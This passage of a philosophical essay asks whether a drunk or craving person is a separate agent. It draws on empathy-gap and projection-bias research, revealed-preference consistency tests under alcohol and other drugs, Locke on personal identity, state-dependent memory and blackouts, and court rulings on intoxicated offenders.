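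A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70% among people who were full both times, and from 78% to about 92% among those who were hungry both times. Each group's hunger was the same on both occasions, so a failure to imagine another state can't explain the switch. Read and van Leeuwen compare the people who switched to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. For the people who were full both times, having the snack in front of them affected the choice more than the difference between hungry and full had a week earlier.

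A choice made in advance doesn't always show what the chooser expects to want. A full person who picks an apple for a hungry afternoon may wrongly expect to want it, or she may know that she will want chocolate and overrule that preference in advance. Read and van Leeuwen recognise this distinction, saying that Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, did not suffer from an empathy gap because he knew that his preferences would change. Their design can't fully rule out that people choosing after lunch were doing the same. Ignorance suggests one agent making a mistake, while overruling looks a little more like one agent governing another. Overruling is a less plausible explanation for the hungry people's choices, because it would be odd for a hungry woman to foresee that she will want an apple next week and insist on a Mars bar.

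The same doubt applies to a result about opioids. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) reports an experiment by Badger and colleagues on 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, which they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose was overdue. When they chose just before a scheduled dose, while craving, they valued the extra dose at a median of $60. Just after a dose, they valued it at $35. They would be in the same condition when they received it either way, so their craving at the time of choice should have made no difference. Craving patients who could have the extra dose immediately valued it at $75. Not craving at the time of choice therefore lowered the value by $25, more than the $15 drop from a five-day wait. However,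 some patients who had just taken a dose may have put a low value on the extra one because they were trying to cut down, and thirteen people is a very small sample.

An experiment on smokers avoids this problem by asking for predictions. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, the psychologist Michael Sayette and colleagues assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while craving, how much they would value smoking at a second session, when they would be craving again. Another made the same prediction while not craving. A third attended only a high-craving session, for comparison. Only the smokers who weren't craving when they made their predictions underestimated how much they would value smoking. As the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* points out, most smokers aren't craving a cigarette when they decide to quit, so they are badly placed to judge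 how hard quitting will be.

According to *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, a 2022 study, smokers who are craving cigarettes instead overestimate how much they will want them later. Its main finding was that smokers with less insight into their own decisions were also less sensitive to reversals in their preferences. The study used money rather than cigarettes, but the result fits the idea that the gap between what people expect to want and what they later want is a failure of self-knowledge.

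Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of its size. They are small and not very independent, since Loewenstein co-wrote the opioid and smoking studies and advised on the snack study. A large retest by a separate team, with predictions and later choices from the same people, would be more useful than another experiment of this size.

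### A formula for the error

In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the gap into a formula. Someone who is now in one state and wants to know how much she will value an option x in another makes this forecast:

forecast = (1 − α) × u(x, future state) + α × u(x, present state)

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a person's present tastes bias their forecast of what they will want. At 0 they predict perfectly, and at 1 they assume they will always want what they want now. Suppose a dose is worth 70 to a patient when he is craving and 30 when he is sated, and α is 0.5. While sated, he forecasts that a dose will be worth (0.5 × 70) + (0.5 × 30) = 50 to him when he craves it. If staying clean is worth 60 to him in either state, he expects to resist, but he takes the dose when the craving comes because it is then worth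 70 to him.

The woman at the bar makes the same kind of error. In the made-up numbers from the start, the taxi is worth 10 to her when sober and 3 when drunk, while more drinks followed by the car are worth 0 and 8. With α at 0.5, she forecasts at six that at midnight the taxi will be worth 6.5 to her and the drinks and car 4. She correctly foresees that the taxi will lose some of its appeal, but she still expects to take it, so she keeps her keys. With α at 0.2, she would forecast 4.4 for the taxi and 6.4 for the drinks and car, and would expect to choose the drinks and car. Her forecast favors the taxi whenever α is above one third, so a modest error can decide whether she takes precautions.

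The snack experiment allows a rough estimate of α. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of people whose hunger would be the same at both times as true preferences, which gives 78% when hungry and 26% when full. Among people choosing while full for an afternoon when they would be hungry, the figure was 22 points below the true 78%. Dividing that by the 52-point gap between the two true preferences implies an α of 0.42. The same calculation for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full gives 0.31. In the opioid experiment, α is at least 0.42 if craving patients forecast correctly and a dose is worth zero or more to a sated patient. Percentages of people aren't utilities, and 13 patients are too few to estimate α precisely, but all these estimates are well above 0 and none requires α to be close to 1.

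The formula also applies to milder states. A coat that will last 100 days and is worth $1 to its owner on an average day, but $3 on a freezing one, is worth $100 in total. A shopper who sees it on a freezing day, with α at 0.5, forecasts $2 a day and values it at $200, so she buys it for $150. On a warm day she would undervalue it. But she can usually come back another day, and undoing a purchase is harder than making one, so Loewenstein and colleagues predict that people will buy too many durable goods on average.

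Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) tested this in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, using real orders for cold-weather goods. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, buyers were about 4% more likely to return the item. The effect is small, but it suggests that people misjudge what they will want later even when they are spending their own money and feel no strong drive.

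Noise may be an exception. People expect to get used to it, but if anything they become more irritated, so they are wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. The simple formula also uses one α for every state, which Loewenstein and colleagues admit is too rigid. Someone might predict her thirst well but her cocaine craving badly.

The model has only one person, with one utility function, u(x, s), who makes one mistake. Yet she makes plans and abandons them without having learned anything new about her options, which is the behaviour that tempts people to talk about two selves. Broken resolutions alone are therefore weak evidence for a second agent.

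### The morning after

People also misjudge states they have already been in. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Loran Nordgren and colleagues asked people to explain past behaviour. People in a hot state, such as fatigue, attributed it mainly to visceral influences, while people in a cold state underestimated those influences and attributed it to other causes. The same was true whether the behaviour was their own or someone else's, and telling people to correct for their current state didn't help. Those who blamed a poor performance on a visceral state were more satisfied with it than those who blamed their own character or ability.

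This should make us cautious about treating the woman's feelings at breakfast as evidence of two agents. Suppose she remembers the whole night and says, "That wasn't me." She may be reporting a real break between two agents. But if she now underestimates how strongly the drink affected her, her behaviour will look senseless to her even if there was only one agent all along. Loewenstein predicted this in 1996, suggesting that people would come to find their own past hot-state behaviour perplexing.

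It is more puzzling that she doesn't learn from one Friday to the next. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein says that people don't seem to learn, however often their states change. That may be a bit too strong. Many people know not to shop for food when they're hungry, and he and his co-authors had earlier allowed that someone could know her general tendency and still make the mistake each time. The woman may tell everyone that she always overdoes it on Fridays, yet believe at six that tonight will be different. She may remember having the urge but not how strong it was. Loewenstein suggests that this is why Alcoholics Anonymous helps, since newcomers keep giving the sober members vivid accounts of miseries that those members have begun to forget.

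### Is the other self a stranger?

In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) come close to the several-agents view when they write that emotions change people so much that it is as if an aroused person were someone else. On this view, people trying to foresee what they will want in another state would face the same problems of empathy and prediction that arise between two individuals. People do misjudge strangers in a similar way.

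People who own a coffee mug usually want more for it than others will pay, apparently because losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners asked for $6.37 on average and buyers offered $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both sides got the direction of the difference right but underestimated its size. If we put these prices into the projection-bias formula, treating the other person's situation as one's own future state, α is 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. These values are not far from the 0.31 and 0.42 for people choosing their own snacks. The goods and methods are too different for a precise comparison, but these results give no sign that people understand themselves in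 another state vastly better than they understand strangers.

If we had direct access to our own wants in every state, we should predict them much better than we predict other people's. The similarity between the two kinds of error is therefore evidence against the idealised picture of a single agent with such access, but it isn't evidence for two agents, because there is a simpler explanation for it.

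Van Boven and colleagues argue that people predict others' reactions by first imagining how they themselves would react in the same situation, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. In one of their experiments, gym users read about hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. After exercising, when they were thirsty themselves, 88% did. Their predictions about how they would feel in the hikers' place shifted similarly, from 61% to 92%. After controlling for these self-predictions, the researchers found no further link between being thirsty and predictions about the hikers. This statistical pattern can't prove the order of the steps, but in a separate study 79% of participants mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place.

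If that is right, people misjudge strangers partly because they have already misjudged themselves. The two errors would then look alike because one contributes to the other, so their similarity gives us no reason to think that a person's self in another state is a stranger.

The sober woman overestimates how much her drunk self will be like her. A single agent who knew herself poorly would make this error, but two agents might too, as the mug owners and buyers did, so it fits both accounts. In another experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people to predict what would most bother a lost winter hiker. When the hiker shared their politics, people who answered outdoors in a Michigan winter were more likely to say the cold than people who answered indoors, but this difference disappeared when the hiker was a political opponent. People seem to project their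 state onto those they regard as similar, and the snack and smoking experiments suggest that they also project it onto themselves in other states. So at six, the woman probably regards the person who will be at the bar at midnight as herself, though she could be wrong.

If no information passed between the states, α would be 1. The rough figures here suggest that people anticipate somewhat more than half of the change, so any barrier is at most partial. But buyers anticipate about as much of what owners want, so even a well-informed forecast wouldn't prove that the forecaster and the person whose wants she predicts are the same agent.

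A more informative experiment would remove the ignorance and test whether any conflict remains. Suppose the woman watches recordings of her last ten Fridays and can then predict her midnight choices accurately. If she now plans around what she will want, by arranging a later taxi and leaving time for the extra drinks, the trouble was mostly bad forecasting by one agent. If she correctly predicts that she will want the car keys and hides them anyway, then, like Ulysses, she disagrees with her later self about what should happen, and better forecasts will not settle the disagreement.

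## Does a drunk or hungry person still choose consistently?

When the woman at the bar hides her car keys from herself, what she wants at six o'clock conflicts with what she expects to want at midnight. That could be a conflict between two agents only if her choices are consistent within each state, which is the first of the five tests.

### How purchases can contradict each other

Economists test for consistent choice using the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It assumes that someone who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper prefers the one she bought. Suppose the woman buys drinks and meals for her table, spending 10 each time, and the bar changes its prices during the evening.

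| | Sober | Drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a drink | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a meal | 2 | 1 |
| What she buys for 10 | 2 drinks, 4 meals | 4 drinks, 2 meals |
| What the other bundle would have cost | 8 | 8 |

When she is sober, she buys two drinks and four meals, though she could have bought four drinks and two meals and had 2 left over. If she always prefers more to less, she must prefer the bundle she bought. When she is drunk, she buys four drinks and two meals, though she could have bought two drinks and four meals and had 2 left over. Each bundle now ranks above the other, which can't happen in a single fixed ranking, so the two purchases together violate GARP. Neither purchase violates it alone, because a contradiction takes at least two choices.

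GARP also rules out longer circles, like the earlier one with gin, beer and water. By Afriat's theorem, set out in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. Someone who passes therefore acts as if she were maximising a utility function, though we don't yet know which one.

If we sort the woman's purchases by state, we can easily find a function she might be maximising in each. She spends a fifth of her money on drinks when sober and four fifths when drunk. If d is drinks and m is meals, maximising d^0.2 × m^0.8 gives her sober purchase and maximising d^0.8 × m^0.2 gives her drunk one. These could be the utility functions of two agents, or one agent's function with exponents that depend on her blood alcohol.

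People make mistakes, so researchers also measure how serious the contradictions are. They shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until no contradiction remains, and use the fraction left as the score. The woman's budgets have to shrink from 10 to 8, so she scores 0.8. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

### Consistency within a state

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, tested people who were already out drinking. According to Nathan E. Science's *An economist walks into a bar* (2014), the researchers took a breathalyser and a laptop to a bar on New York's Lower East Side and asked 317 people to choose between combinations of sliders and dumplings, or between cash lotteries. People well over the driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people did. They also did about as well on the independence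 axiom, which says that if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both shouldn't change your preference.

In a third experiment, Burghart and colleagues tested attitudes to risk. Men's choices did not vary with their blood alcohol. Women with little alcohol in their blood avoided risk more than men did, but women who had drunk more were more willing to gamble. The researchers estimated that the difference between the sexes would disappear at nearly twice the driving limit.

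Nathan E. Science concludes that even very drunk participants made sensible choices, which goes too far. A woman who would rather drive than take a taxi every time she is drunk is consistent, and so is a man who spends his whole budget on dumplings whatever they cost. GARP doesn't test whether people have weighed their options carefully, or whether doing what they want will get them killed.

The people in the bar had also chosen how much to drink. *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making* (Bregu, Deck and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is a problem because heavy drinkers may have different attitudes to risk even when sober, and people may drink on nights when they already feel like acting silly. Drunk people who can still complete a series of choices on a laptop may also tolerate alcohol unusually well, which would make alcohol look less damaging than it is.

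Bregu and colleagues avoided this by randomly giving 82 people tonic water with either a trace of vodka or a dose aimed at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Alcohol had no significant effect on their gambles or choice of snacks, though it made them more generous and cooperative in games with other people. The study didn't test GARP, but its results cast some doubt on the change in women's risk-taking in the bar. So does the Milan experiment, where Corazzini and colleagues found signs that alcohol made women more cautious. The consistency found in the bar may therefore be less impressive than it looks, because people can easily stay consistent if their preferences haven't changed.

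Burghart and Gillinder Bedi later tested other drugs, giving 15 people THC (the main active ingredient of cannabis), MDMA (ecstasy) and a placebo, in random order and a week apart. In each session, people chose between cash and time on their phones on 11 different budgets. *This is your rationality on drugs* (2022) reports that the consistency score fell below 0.999 in only 3 of 43 sessions. Because the order was random, the results don't depend on who chooses to take which drug. But with so few choices, the near-perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* used a more demanding test and found that no participant satisfied GARP exactly, though all of them were far from choosing at random. Most of these experiments also offered only two goods at a time, and a circle like gin, beer and water needs at least three options.

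The main hunger experiment is Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, which analysed 46 students who came to the laboratory twice after fasting for 12 hours. They got sandwiches before starting one session and nothing before the other. In each session, they divided tokens between two lotteries on 50 different budgets. On an index where 0 means perfect consistency, they averaged 0.05 when hungry and 0.07 when fed, a difference much smaller than the usual variation between students.

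Shabat-Simon and colleagues conclude that hunger made people take more risks, but their evidence is weak. In a separate task, students gambled for money 32% of the time when hungry and 31% when fed. The researchers found a difference only when they accounted for an enzyme in saliva that rises after eating. Within the hungry session, students whose enzyme levels suggested greater hunger were more likely to gamble. Yet the enzyme levels did not correlate with how hungry the students said they were.

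The consistency result also calls for caution. The researchers warn that they can't rule out an effect of hunger, because students were so consistent in both sessions that there was little room to see a change, and a longer fast might have a larger effect. They also excluded three students whose gambles looked random. This is reasonable when studying risk-taking, but it could hide an effect on consistency, since those students may be the ones whose choices had become inconsistent.

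*The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* (Lazzaro, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) gives a better example of preferences changing while choices stay consistent. The researchers tested 36 women in each of four phases of the menstrual cycle, which they confirmed with blood samples. On each visit the women chose among bundles of cookies and milk on 11 budgets, a task copied from the one in the bar, and then ate and drank one of the bundles they had picked. They also accepted or refused gambles in which they could lose real money.

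| Phase | Consistency score | Weight of losing $1, relative to gaining $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Menstruation | 0.963 | 1.73 |
| Between menstruation and ovulation | 0.980 | 1.78 |
| Ovulation | 0.967 | 1.46 |
| After ovulation | 0.978 | 1.74 |

The consistency scores barely changed. All were above 0.95, which researchers commonly treat as consistent enough, and a comparison group of 36 men scored 0.976. But the women minded losses noticeably less while ovulating. Lazzaro and colleagues infer that women always maximise some utility function, but that the function changes over the month. However, the change appeared in the gambles, while the consistency scores came from choices of cookies and milk, so these results don't show that the women's taste for cookies changed.

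### Pooling the choices

All of these experiments scored each state separately. If the woman at the bar took part in one, she would pass at six, when she is sober, and again at midnight, when she is drunk. The clash between her two sets of choices would show up only if someone scored them together.

Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025), in *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, made this criticism of the earlier work, including the bar study, and ran their own pooled test. They gave 129 people hydrocortisone (a synthetic form of the stress hormone cortisol), yohimbine (which increases the release of noradrenaline), both, or a placebo, and analysed data from 119 of them. Participants divided money between themselves and either their best friend or a stranger, and the recipient often received less than the participant gave up. For example,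 if someone with €20 gave up €5, the friend might receive only €1.67. Participants made 20 choices for each recipient before taking the pills, then 20 more for each recipient at each of three times over about the next three hours. The researchers then scored all 80 choices for each recipient together.

The drugs had no detectable effect on the pooled scores. But they also didn't detectably change how much people gave, so there was no change of preference for the pooled scores to reveal. The participants didn't feel very different either. Only those on yohimbine alone reported clearly more stress than the placebo group, and only at one of the three times. People also couldn't tell which drug they had taken. Lüpken and colleagues have the right method, but the woman at midnight is in a much stronger state than their participants were.

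Even a pooled test can miss a large change. Suppose only the prices vary, and the woman always spends 2 of her 10 on drinks when sober and 8 when drunk.

| Prices when sober (drink, meal) | Sober purchase | Prices when drunk (drink, meal) | Drunk purchase | Cost of the other bundle, each time | Violates GARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 drinks, 4 meals | 2, 1 | 4 drinks, 2 meals | 8 | Yes |
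| 1, 2 | 2 drinks, 4 meals | 1, 2 | 8 drinks, 1 meal | 10 | No |
| 2, 1 | 1 drink, 8 meals | 1, 2 | 8 drinks, 1 meal | 17 | No |

In the second row she goes from two drinks to eight at the same prices, and her choices still satisfy GARP. Both bundles cost 10, so she might like them equally and have picked a different one each time. In the third row she could not have afforded the other bundle on either occasion, and she looks like someone who buys whatever is cheap. Her tastes change just as much in all three rows, but only the prices in the first row reveal the change. A good pooled test therefore needs many budgets, including some where the thing people have come to want is more expensive.

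People have more chances to contradict themselves when they make more choices, so 100 choices from a sober and a drunk evening combined will tend to score lower for consistency than 50 from either evening. Researchers should compare them with 100 choices from two sober evenings. They should also use goods whose appeal is likely to change with the person's state. For patients craving heroin, who bid more for things that reminded them of drugs, a lighter and a bag of crisps would be a better pair than cookies and milk.

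### Paying twice for the same keys

The woman could also lose money because of this conflict. Suppose the bar's owner charges $5 to lock her keys in a safe and $20 to take them out again. While sober, she would pay up to $10 to make sure she doesn't have the keys at midnight, but once drunk she would pay up to $30 to have them then.

With α at 0.5 in the projection-bias formula, she predicts at six that the keys will be worth (0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × −10) = $10 to her at midnight. She expects to want the keys, but not enough to pay $20 for them, so she thinks the safe will stop her and pays the $5. At midnight the keys are worth $30 to her, so she pays the $20 too. She has her keys, as she would have if she had done nothing, but she has spent $25, which comes to $1,300 a year if she does this every Friday.

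Philosophers call this a money pump, and use it to argue that a rational agent shouldn't have preferences that let other people drain her money. This one works only if the woman's earlier and later preferences conflict and she fails to predict what she will do. If she knew at six that she would later pay to open the safe, she would keep her $5 or look for a safe that the owner would refuse to open.

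But we can't tell from the loss how many agents there are. If one neighbour pays a gatekeeper to shut a gate and another pays him to open it again, he ends up richer and the gate is back where it was, but neither neighbour has been irrational. They have different aims and haven't reached a deal. The woman's case differs because both payments come out of one bank account. That gives her a good reason to settle the conflict, but a married couple with a joint account would have the same reason.

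Choices that were consistent within each state but contradictory when pooled would not settle how many agents there are either, because a model with one agent can produce them. *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication* (McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, 2021) adds two parameters to a standard model of sober choice. One makes a drinker's perception of the options noisier, and the other changes how much attention she pays to each of their features. If alcohol mainly added noise, her midnight choices would contradict each other. If it mainly shifted her attention, say from the risk of a crash to the convenience of driving, her midnight choices would agree with each other but contradict the ones she made sober at six, as a separate agent's would.

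So far, the evidence suggests that alcohol changes what people choose without making their choices seriously inconsistent, at least among people who can still do the tasks. The first test is therefore compatible with either a separate drunk agent or one agent whose tastes or attention have shifted. At a high enough dose, a person's choices would presumably become too inconsistent to count as those of a separate agent.

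## If the sober person cannot remember, who acted while drunk?

Suppose the woman at the bar gets very drunk one Friday, drives home at midnight and hits a parked car. At breakfast she remembers booking the taxi at six, but nothing after eleven. Because she can't remember driving, it can seem that a different agent drove the car.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. It does this through consciousness, so a person extends only as far into the past as her consciousness of past actions. A human being, which Locke calls a "man", lasts as long as a living body does, so one man could be two persons. Locke imagines two consciousnesses that share a body, one active by day and the other by night, with no access to each other. He thinks they would be two persons,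 as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, the chapter of the *Essay* that contains this example, Locke calls "person" a forensic term, one we use to assign actions and blame. He argues that punishing Socrates awake for what only Socrates asleep was conscious of would be like punishing a man for what his identical twin did. Locke thought the law was partly consistent with this view, since it did not punish a sane man for what he had done while mad.

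Courts punished sober men for what they had done while drunk, even when the men remembered nothing. Locke explains this by saying that a court can prove what the man did, but the man can't prove that he has forgotten it, and judges can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He thinks it reasonable to expect that on Judgement Day, when God reveals the secrets of every heart, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing about.

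Scholars disagree about whether Locke thought it just for human courts to punish the drunkard. Boeker, in *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity*, reads him as holding that the punishment is ultimately unjust. Loque (2022), in *John Locke e a Identidade Pessoal*, reads him as holding that it is just, and Locke does write that human courts "justly punish" the drunkard.

### Objections to Locke

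Loque argues that Locke can't justify punishing a man for something he did while drunk and can't remember. The defendant would have to prove that he doesn't remember it, but nobody else can inspect his memory. A court that convicts him anyway assumes that the same man must be the same person, which Locke denies.

Locke's friend William Molyneux thought courts had a better reason to punish crimes committed while drunk. Getting drunk is voluntary and itself a crime, he argued, so it can't excuse another crime. He compared the drunkard to a poacher who shoots at a deer and accidentally kills a man. Locke replied that if a court may punish someone for an act he is admittedly not conscious of, "it overturns my hypothesis". He also imagined a man who gets a fever from drinking and commits a crime while delirious. If we would excuse him, Locke asked, how can we punish a man who was in a drunken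 frenzy without the fever?

Molyneux answered that people can fake delirium as well as drunkenness, yet the law excuses only delirium, so the difference must be that people usually choose to drink. In the last of their four letters on the subject, Locke conceded that courts should not presume in a drunkard's favour that he has forgotten, because his drunkenness was voluntary. But he never accepted that the choice to drink could justify punishing someone who really had forgotten.

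Other critics attacked the theory of identity itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes two well-known objections. Joseph Butler argued that the theory is circular, because being conscious that I am the same person presupposes that I am. Thomas Reid imagined a young officer who captures an enemy flag and remembers being flogged as a boy. Later, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If memory makes the general the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, then the general must be the same person as the boy. But the theory also implies that he isn't, because he doesn't remember being the boy.

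The woman's night out produces a similar contradiction. At midnight she remembers booking the taxi, and at breakfast she still does. If memory determines whether she is the same person, then at both times she is the same person as the woman who booked it, so she is the same person at midnight and at breakfast. But at breakfast she remembers nothing about midnight, so by the same test she is a different person.

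The usual repair is to say that a chain of memories can make someone the same person at two times, even if at one she can't remember the other. The woman is then one person all night, because her drunk and sober memories both lead back to six o'clock. But that gives up Locke's reason for excusing the drunkard. Many scholars, including Boeker, deny that Locke meant only memory by "consciousness", so he may have had a better reply.

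Leibniz, in *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, denied that identity requires memory. He believed that every past thought leaves some effect, however confused, and that people could recover many forgotten things with the right prompting. Experiments have since shown that prompting can bring back some of what people forget after being drunk, but probably not all of it.

### Memories that come back with the drink

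Psychology Wiki quotes a nineteenth-century story about an Irish warehouse porter who lost a valuable parcel while drunk. He had no idea where it was when sober, but the next time he got drunk, he remembered leaving it at a certain house, and he got it back. The storyteller concluded that the porter "must have had two souls", one for each state. The story is third-hand, as a Dr Abel told it to a Mr Combe, who wrote it down. However, psychologists have found milder versions of the same effect.

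In 1964, Donald Overton trained rats to escape an electric shock by turning one way in a T-shaped maze while they were drugged with the anaesthetic pentobarbital. Without the drug, they behaved as if they had never learned this. When he drugged them again, they turned the correct way. Psychologists call this state-dependent memory. The memory still exists, but it is harder to retrieve in a different state.

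In *Alcohol and recall* (1969), Donald Goodwin and colleagues tested whether people remember better when they are in the same state as when they learned. Men did memory tasks drunk or sober, then took further tests a day later in the same state or the other one. Those who had learned while drunk recalled more if they were drunk again for the test. But when the men only had to recognise what they had seen, changing state made no significant difference.

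Eich (1980), in *The cue-dependent nature of state-dependent retrieval*, found the same pattern across 27 studies of alcohol, marijuana and other drugs. Only 26 of the 57 comparisons in these studies had found state-dependent memory. Eich set aside seven comparisons in which the dose had probably been too low and sorted the rest by the help people received during the test.

| Help during the test | State-dependent memory found | Not found |
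|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 3 |
| A related item from the original list | 1 | 10 |
| The item itself, to recognise | 2 | 11 |

According to Eich, the drugged state is one of several possible reminders. Suppose someone reads the word "daisy" while drunk. Her memory of it may include both that a daisy is a flower and that she was drunk. When she is sober, her state no longer helps her recall the word, but hearing someone say "flowers" can.

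In one of the experiments, 15 students learned lists of words after smoking marijuana or a placebo, and tried to recall them four hours later. Without help, they remembered fewer words if their state had changed between learning and recall. When they saw category names such as "flowers", the disadvantage disappeared. Rats trained to turn one way in a maze, either on the tranquilliser Librium or without it, turned at random when tested in the other state. But rats that heard the same tone during training and testing turned the correct way in both states.

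Eich co-wrote the studies behind nine of the 23 successes in tests without reminders, and he suspected that many failures had never been published. So state-dependent memory may be less common than the table suggests. But reminders make a large difference, which also appears within single experiments that tested the same people with and without them.

The effect also occurs without drugs. Eich describes scuba divers who learned words either underwater or on land. They recalled 35% of the words when tested in the same place and 24% when tested in the other, but the change of place barely affected their ability to recognise the words. Similarly, the porter might not have needed another drink if somebody had walked him past the house. A change of place doesn't turn a diver into a different agent, so a similar loss of memory between drunk and sober is weak evidence for two agents.

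### Memories that never form

A person who has had a complete blackout may have no memory to retrieve. *Alcohol-Induced Blackout* divides memory into taking in an experience, storing it and retrieving it, and explains that alcohol mainly disrupts the first step. People in a blackout can still use what they learned before drinking, keep track of things for a few seconds and even hold a conversation. But according to *Binge Drinking and the Young Brain*, information stops passing from short-term to long-term storage. Blackouts can happen to any drinker, usually when blood alcohol rises quickly.

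Goodwin and colleagues distinguished complete from partial blackouts based on interviews with 100 people in hospital for alcoholism, 64 of whom had had blackouts. *What Happened?*, a review of research on alcohol and memory, explains that people can't recall anything from a complete blackout, however much others prompt them. After a partial blackout, reminders help, and one recovered memory often leads to others.

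A partial blackout is therefore more like the porter's problem. Alcohol may have kept the drinker from properly taking in where and when something happened, which makes the memory hard to find without help. Small doses can have a milder effect of this kind. *The morning after the night before* reports that low doses impair recall of words when people have no cues, but not when they see part of the word.

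Blackouts and state-dependent memory may also be related. Kent, Gunn and colleagues (1986), in *Individual differences in state-dependent retrieval effects of alcohol intoxication*, tested 12 people repeatedly and found that some showed state-dependent memory three times as often as others. It was more frequent in people with a history of blackouts and heavy drinking. With so few people, we can't tell whether blackouts and state-dependent memory share a cause or whether heavy drinking makes both more likely.

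There is still no objective test for a blackout, so researchers have to rely on what drinkers say they can't remember. A modern judge therefore has much the same problem as the judges Locke described, who could not tell whether a drunk person had really forgotten what he did.

### A barrier or a hole?

The third of the five tests is whether information fails to pass between a person's states. Most information seems to pass from the sober state to the drunk one. Even in a blackout, the woman at midnight can speak English, recognise her friends and find her way home. She probably also knows why she booked the taxi, because she booked it before she started drinking.

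After a complete blackout, a person can learn what she did while drunk only from other people or from evidence such as a dent in her car. If no lasting memory formed, she won't remember it the next time she is drunk either. She may not even remember at half past twelve, while still drunk, what she did at midnight.

The drinker draws on the same memories whether drunk or sober, unlike Locke's day and night persons, who each have memories the other can't reach. What happened at midnight is missing from those shared memories. Some sedatives cause a similar gap. A patient may answer a doctor's questions during a procedure and remember none of it afterwards, but we don't conclude that a second patient answered.

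The porter is a better candidate for two agents, because when drunk he remembered something he couldn't remember sober. To make a strong case, a researcher would have to find someone who could describe earlier drunken evenings in detail when drunk, but couldn't recall them sober even with good reminders. The case would be stronger if she also forgot her sober plans whenever she drank. Ordinary state-dependent memory falls well short of this, because reminders usually bring the memories back.

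Memory is only one thing that could make her a single agent. Derek Parfit also counted lasting intentions, beliefs and desires, while Christine Korsgaard emphasised the need to act with one body over time. If the woman takes the taxi at midnight because she planned to at six o'clock, that connects her sober and drunk selves even if she never remembers the ride.

Forgetting an action also differs from not knowing what one is doing at the time, and Loque points out that Locke's comparison between a drunkard and a sleepwalker obscures this difference. The woman may know at midnight that she is driving, and a blackout then removes only her later memory of it. A sleepwalker may not know what he is doing while he does it. We can therefore ask which agent drove the car, whereas there may have been no agent acting when the sleepwalker moved.

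### What courts have done

Courts have to decide how to treat drunk offenders even though philosophers disagree. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), Robert Majewski had attacked people at a pub and then police officers after taking drugs and alcohol, and said he had blanked out. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, upheld his convictions for assault. It held that drunkenness could help show that a defendant lacked the specific intention required for a crime like murder, but could not excuse an assault, which requires only recklessness. Majewski had been reckless in getting so intoxicated. The judges also thought the public needed protection from people who become violent when drunk.

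This is close to Molyneux's view that choosing to drink makes the drinker responsible for what follows. But that reasoning doesn't require the one who chose to drink and the one who acted while drunk to be the same agent. Someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead can be responsible for a bite without biting anyone. If the woman's sober and drunk selves were two agents, we could blame the sober one for releasing the drunk one, though that would be a different offence from driving the car.

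*R v Kingston* (1994) is harder to explain this way. Barry Kingston sexually assaulted a 15-year-old boy. He said that another man, who wanted material to blackmail him, had secretly drugged him beforehand. Kingston was attracted to boys but claimed that he would have controlled himself without the drug. The House of Lords held that he was guilty if he had intended the assault, even if the drug had weakened his self-control and he had not chosen to take it, though a judge could take the drugging into account when sentencing him. The court treated the drugged man's intention as Kingston's own, which makes this the closest of these cases to a ruling about identity. But it assumed without argument that there was one defendant. It also worried that a new defence would be easy to fake.

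Courts have a practical reason to assume that the drunk and sober person are the same agent, since they can't imprison one without the other. So their decisions are weak evidence about how many agents there are.

*Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996) began when police found James Egelhoff drunk in the back of a car, with two people shot dead in the front and his gun on the floor. More than an hour later, his blood alcohol was still 0.36%, four and a half times the present driving limit in most of the United States. He said he couldn't remember what had happened and had been too drunk to commit the killings. Under Montana law, jurors could not consider his voluntary drunkenness when deciding whether he had killed purposely or knowingly. The US Supreme Court upheld that law by five votes to four. In the leading opinion, four justices relied mainly on legal tradition, but also argued that such a rule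 could deter drunken violence and reflect the moral view that people are responsible for impairing themselves.

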